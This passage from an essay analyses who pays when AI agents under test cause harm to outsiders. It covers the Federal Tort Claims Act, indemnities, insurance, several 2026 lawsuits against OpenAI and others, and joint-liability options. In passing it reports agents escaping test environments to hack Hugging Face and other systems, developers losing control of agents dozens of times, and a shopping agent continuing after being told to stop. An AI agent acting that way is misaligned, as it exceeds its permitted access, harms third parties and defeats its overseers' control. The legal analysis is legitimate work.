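A US agency that tested AI agents, such as NIST, would come under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but they must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years. One of the Act's large exceptions covers decisions that involve judgement about public policy, which could include a choice to leave agents connected to the internet because a sealed test would be less realistic. The exception does not apply if employees ignored a specific mandatory rule, such as a NIST requirement to check every connection before a run. A detailed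 rule therefore makes an agency's tests safer but also makes the agency easier to sue, so it might hesitate to write one.

The Act also excludes most claims based on deceit, claims that arise abroad, and claims for the carelessness of independent contractors. In a 1972 case about damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom, the US Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't allow strict liability. An American whose computer was damaged by an agent could therefore have a better claim against a private company than against the government for the same test.

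### What contracts can settle, and for whom

The developer, evaluator and supplier can decide many of these matters in advance. Their contract can define the scope of the test, including who must confirm that the network is closed. It can also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Irregular might promise to reimburse Anthropic for claims arising from a badly configured network, and Anthropic might promise the same for claims arising from its instructions. The PyPI incident involved both, so the contract would also have to specify how to divide a loss with two causes.

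An indemnity between two companies doesn't prevent an outsider from suing either of them. Mondaq describes the affected party as "outside the contractual chain", and that party never agreed to any cap on liability the companies set. The indemnity also protects the company that receives it only up to the amount the other company can pay.

Insurance can make up the difference. A developer could require each supplier to carry, say, $20 million of cover for harm to third parties, under a policy that doesn't exclude acts by autonomous software. But California law forbids insurers to pay for an insured company's wilful acts. If a victim proved that a small supplier had intentionally broken into the victim's systems, it could win the case but be unable to collect from the insurer, whereas the insurance would still apply if the court found only carelessness.

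The SC Media column focuses more on notifying customers. Most contracts require an evaluator to tell a customer about a problem in that customer's own test. The column argues that if an evaluator finds a serious fault during one customer's test, it should have to notify every customer whose runs used the same set-up. It also proposes a "retrospective mapping right", which would let customers ask the evaluator to check their old runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

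Suppose a supplier discovers in October that one version of its environment had an open connection between March and June. A customer that ran 400 tests in that period would learn which tests used the faulty version and when, whether any traffic went outside, and which logs no longer exist. It could then look for people its agents had reached. Without the right to this information, the customer and those people might never learn that anything had gone wrong. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop wanted similar terms, including audit rights and commitments to keep evidence, because vendors hold so many of the records.

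The proposed right belongs to the customer, so it helps an outsider only if the customer passes on what it learns. The parties could also let anyone whose system an agent enters enforce the notice clause. Since 1999, English law has allowed contracts to give rights to a class of unnamed outsiders. A developer seems unlikely to agree to this unless a regulator or an insurer insists.

### The claims so far

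By mid-November 2026, four lawsuits had cited test incidents, but none of the claimants said an agent had broken into their own systems. There was no public sign of a criminal charge, a settlement with a victim or a ruling on liability.

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing something else to do so. That law lets a computer's owner sue for damages, but Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST doesn't claim to have been hacked. It relies instead on the state's unfair competition law, which allows private suits over businesses' unlawful acts if the claimant lost money or property as a result. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says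 it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's argument has some chance of succeeding.

Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the hacking law requires, may be harder. California's new rule stops the company from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it doesn't establish what the company knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

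An earlier dispute gives LASST some help. According to Alston & Bird, a federal court provisionally ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from entering password-protected parts of Amazon's site, though the order is on hold during an appeal. The judge applied existing hacking law to an agent without much difficulty. But Amazon had told Perplexity to stop and its agent continued to access the site, so intent was much easier to find than in a test that went wrong.

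California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that outsiders should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

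California wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing its old transcripts. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, each person who saw a misleading safety promise. OpenAI says in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found.

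Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The suit also covers unrelated complaints about children's use of ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. These claimants want orders about future conduct rather than compensation.

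So even if all four suits succeeded, the companies whose systems the agents entered might receive little or nothing. Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long fight with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release complete records of the attack and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. A small firm with the same complaint would have much less bargaining power than Hugging Face, which was famous, had evidence and agreed within weeks to sell itself to Nvidia.

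### Three ways to divide the bill

Legislators could simplify this by deciding in advance who compensates an outsider harmed by a test. They could choose whoever controlled the test environment, whoever supplied the model, or both.

The party that controls the environment can usually prevent the harm most easily. Irregular could have closed its network, and AISI could have used an allowlist. But control can be divided, as it was between Irregular and Anthropic in the PyPI incident, and the harmed security firm might then spend a year arguing about which of them to sue.

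Developers can prevent some harm too, because some models target outsiders far more often than others. Developers are more likely to have the money to pay for harm. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not design AISI's July test, and a developer that had to pay for every outside evaluator's mistakes would have good reason to refuse access, or to demand so much control that the test was no longer independent.

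Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either party, and the two then divide the cost between themselves. In a hypothetical case, an agent does $3 million of damage, and the court finds the environment supplier 60% at fault and the developer 40%. If the supplier can pay only $500,000, the victim can collect the remaining $2.5 million from the developer.

| Who answers to the victim | What the victim receives | What the developer pays | Main weakness |
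|---|---|---|---|
| The environment supplier alone | $500,000 | Nothing | A small supplier can't cover a large loss |
| The developer alone | $3 million | $3 million | The supplier has less reason to be careful |
| Both, each for its own share | $1.7 million | $1.2 million | The victim bears the supplier's inability to pay |
| Both jointly | $3 million | $2.5 million | The developer pays $1.3 million more than its share |

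Joint liability protects the victim best while keeping the supplier liable. It is hard on the developer in this example, but the developer chose the supplier and could have insisted on more insurance, while the victim could do neither. The balance is different for a government evaluator such as AISI. AISI decided how its agents could use the internet, and its department can pay, so making the department pay first would protect victims without giving developers a new reason to withhold their models. A developer that had concealed a known problem with its model should still have to contribute. When the developer runs the test itself, as OpenAI did in July, all of these rules lead to the same result.

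Changing who pays would not change which losses can be recovered. The security firm in the PyPI case could still recover nothing if a court decided that its $200,000 loss was purely financial. A statute could fix that by letting anyone whose system an agent enters during a test recover the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing it. The CFAA already counts such costs as losses, but only for victims who can prove that somebody meant to break in.
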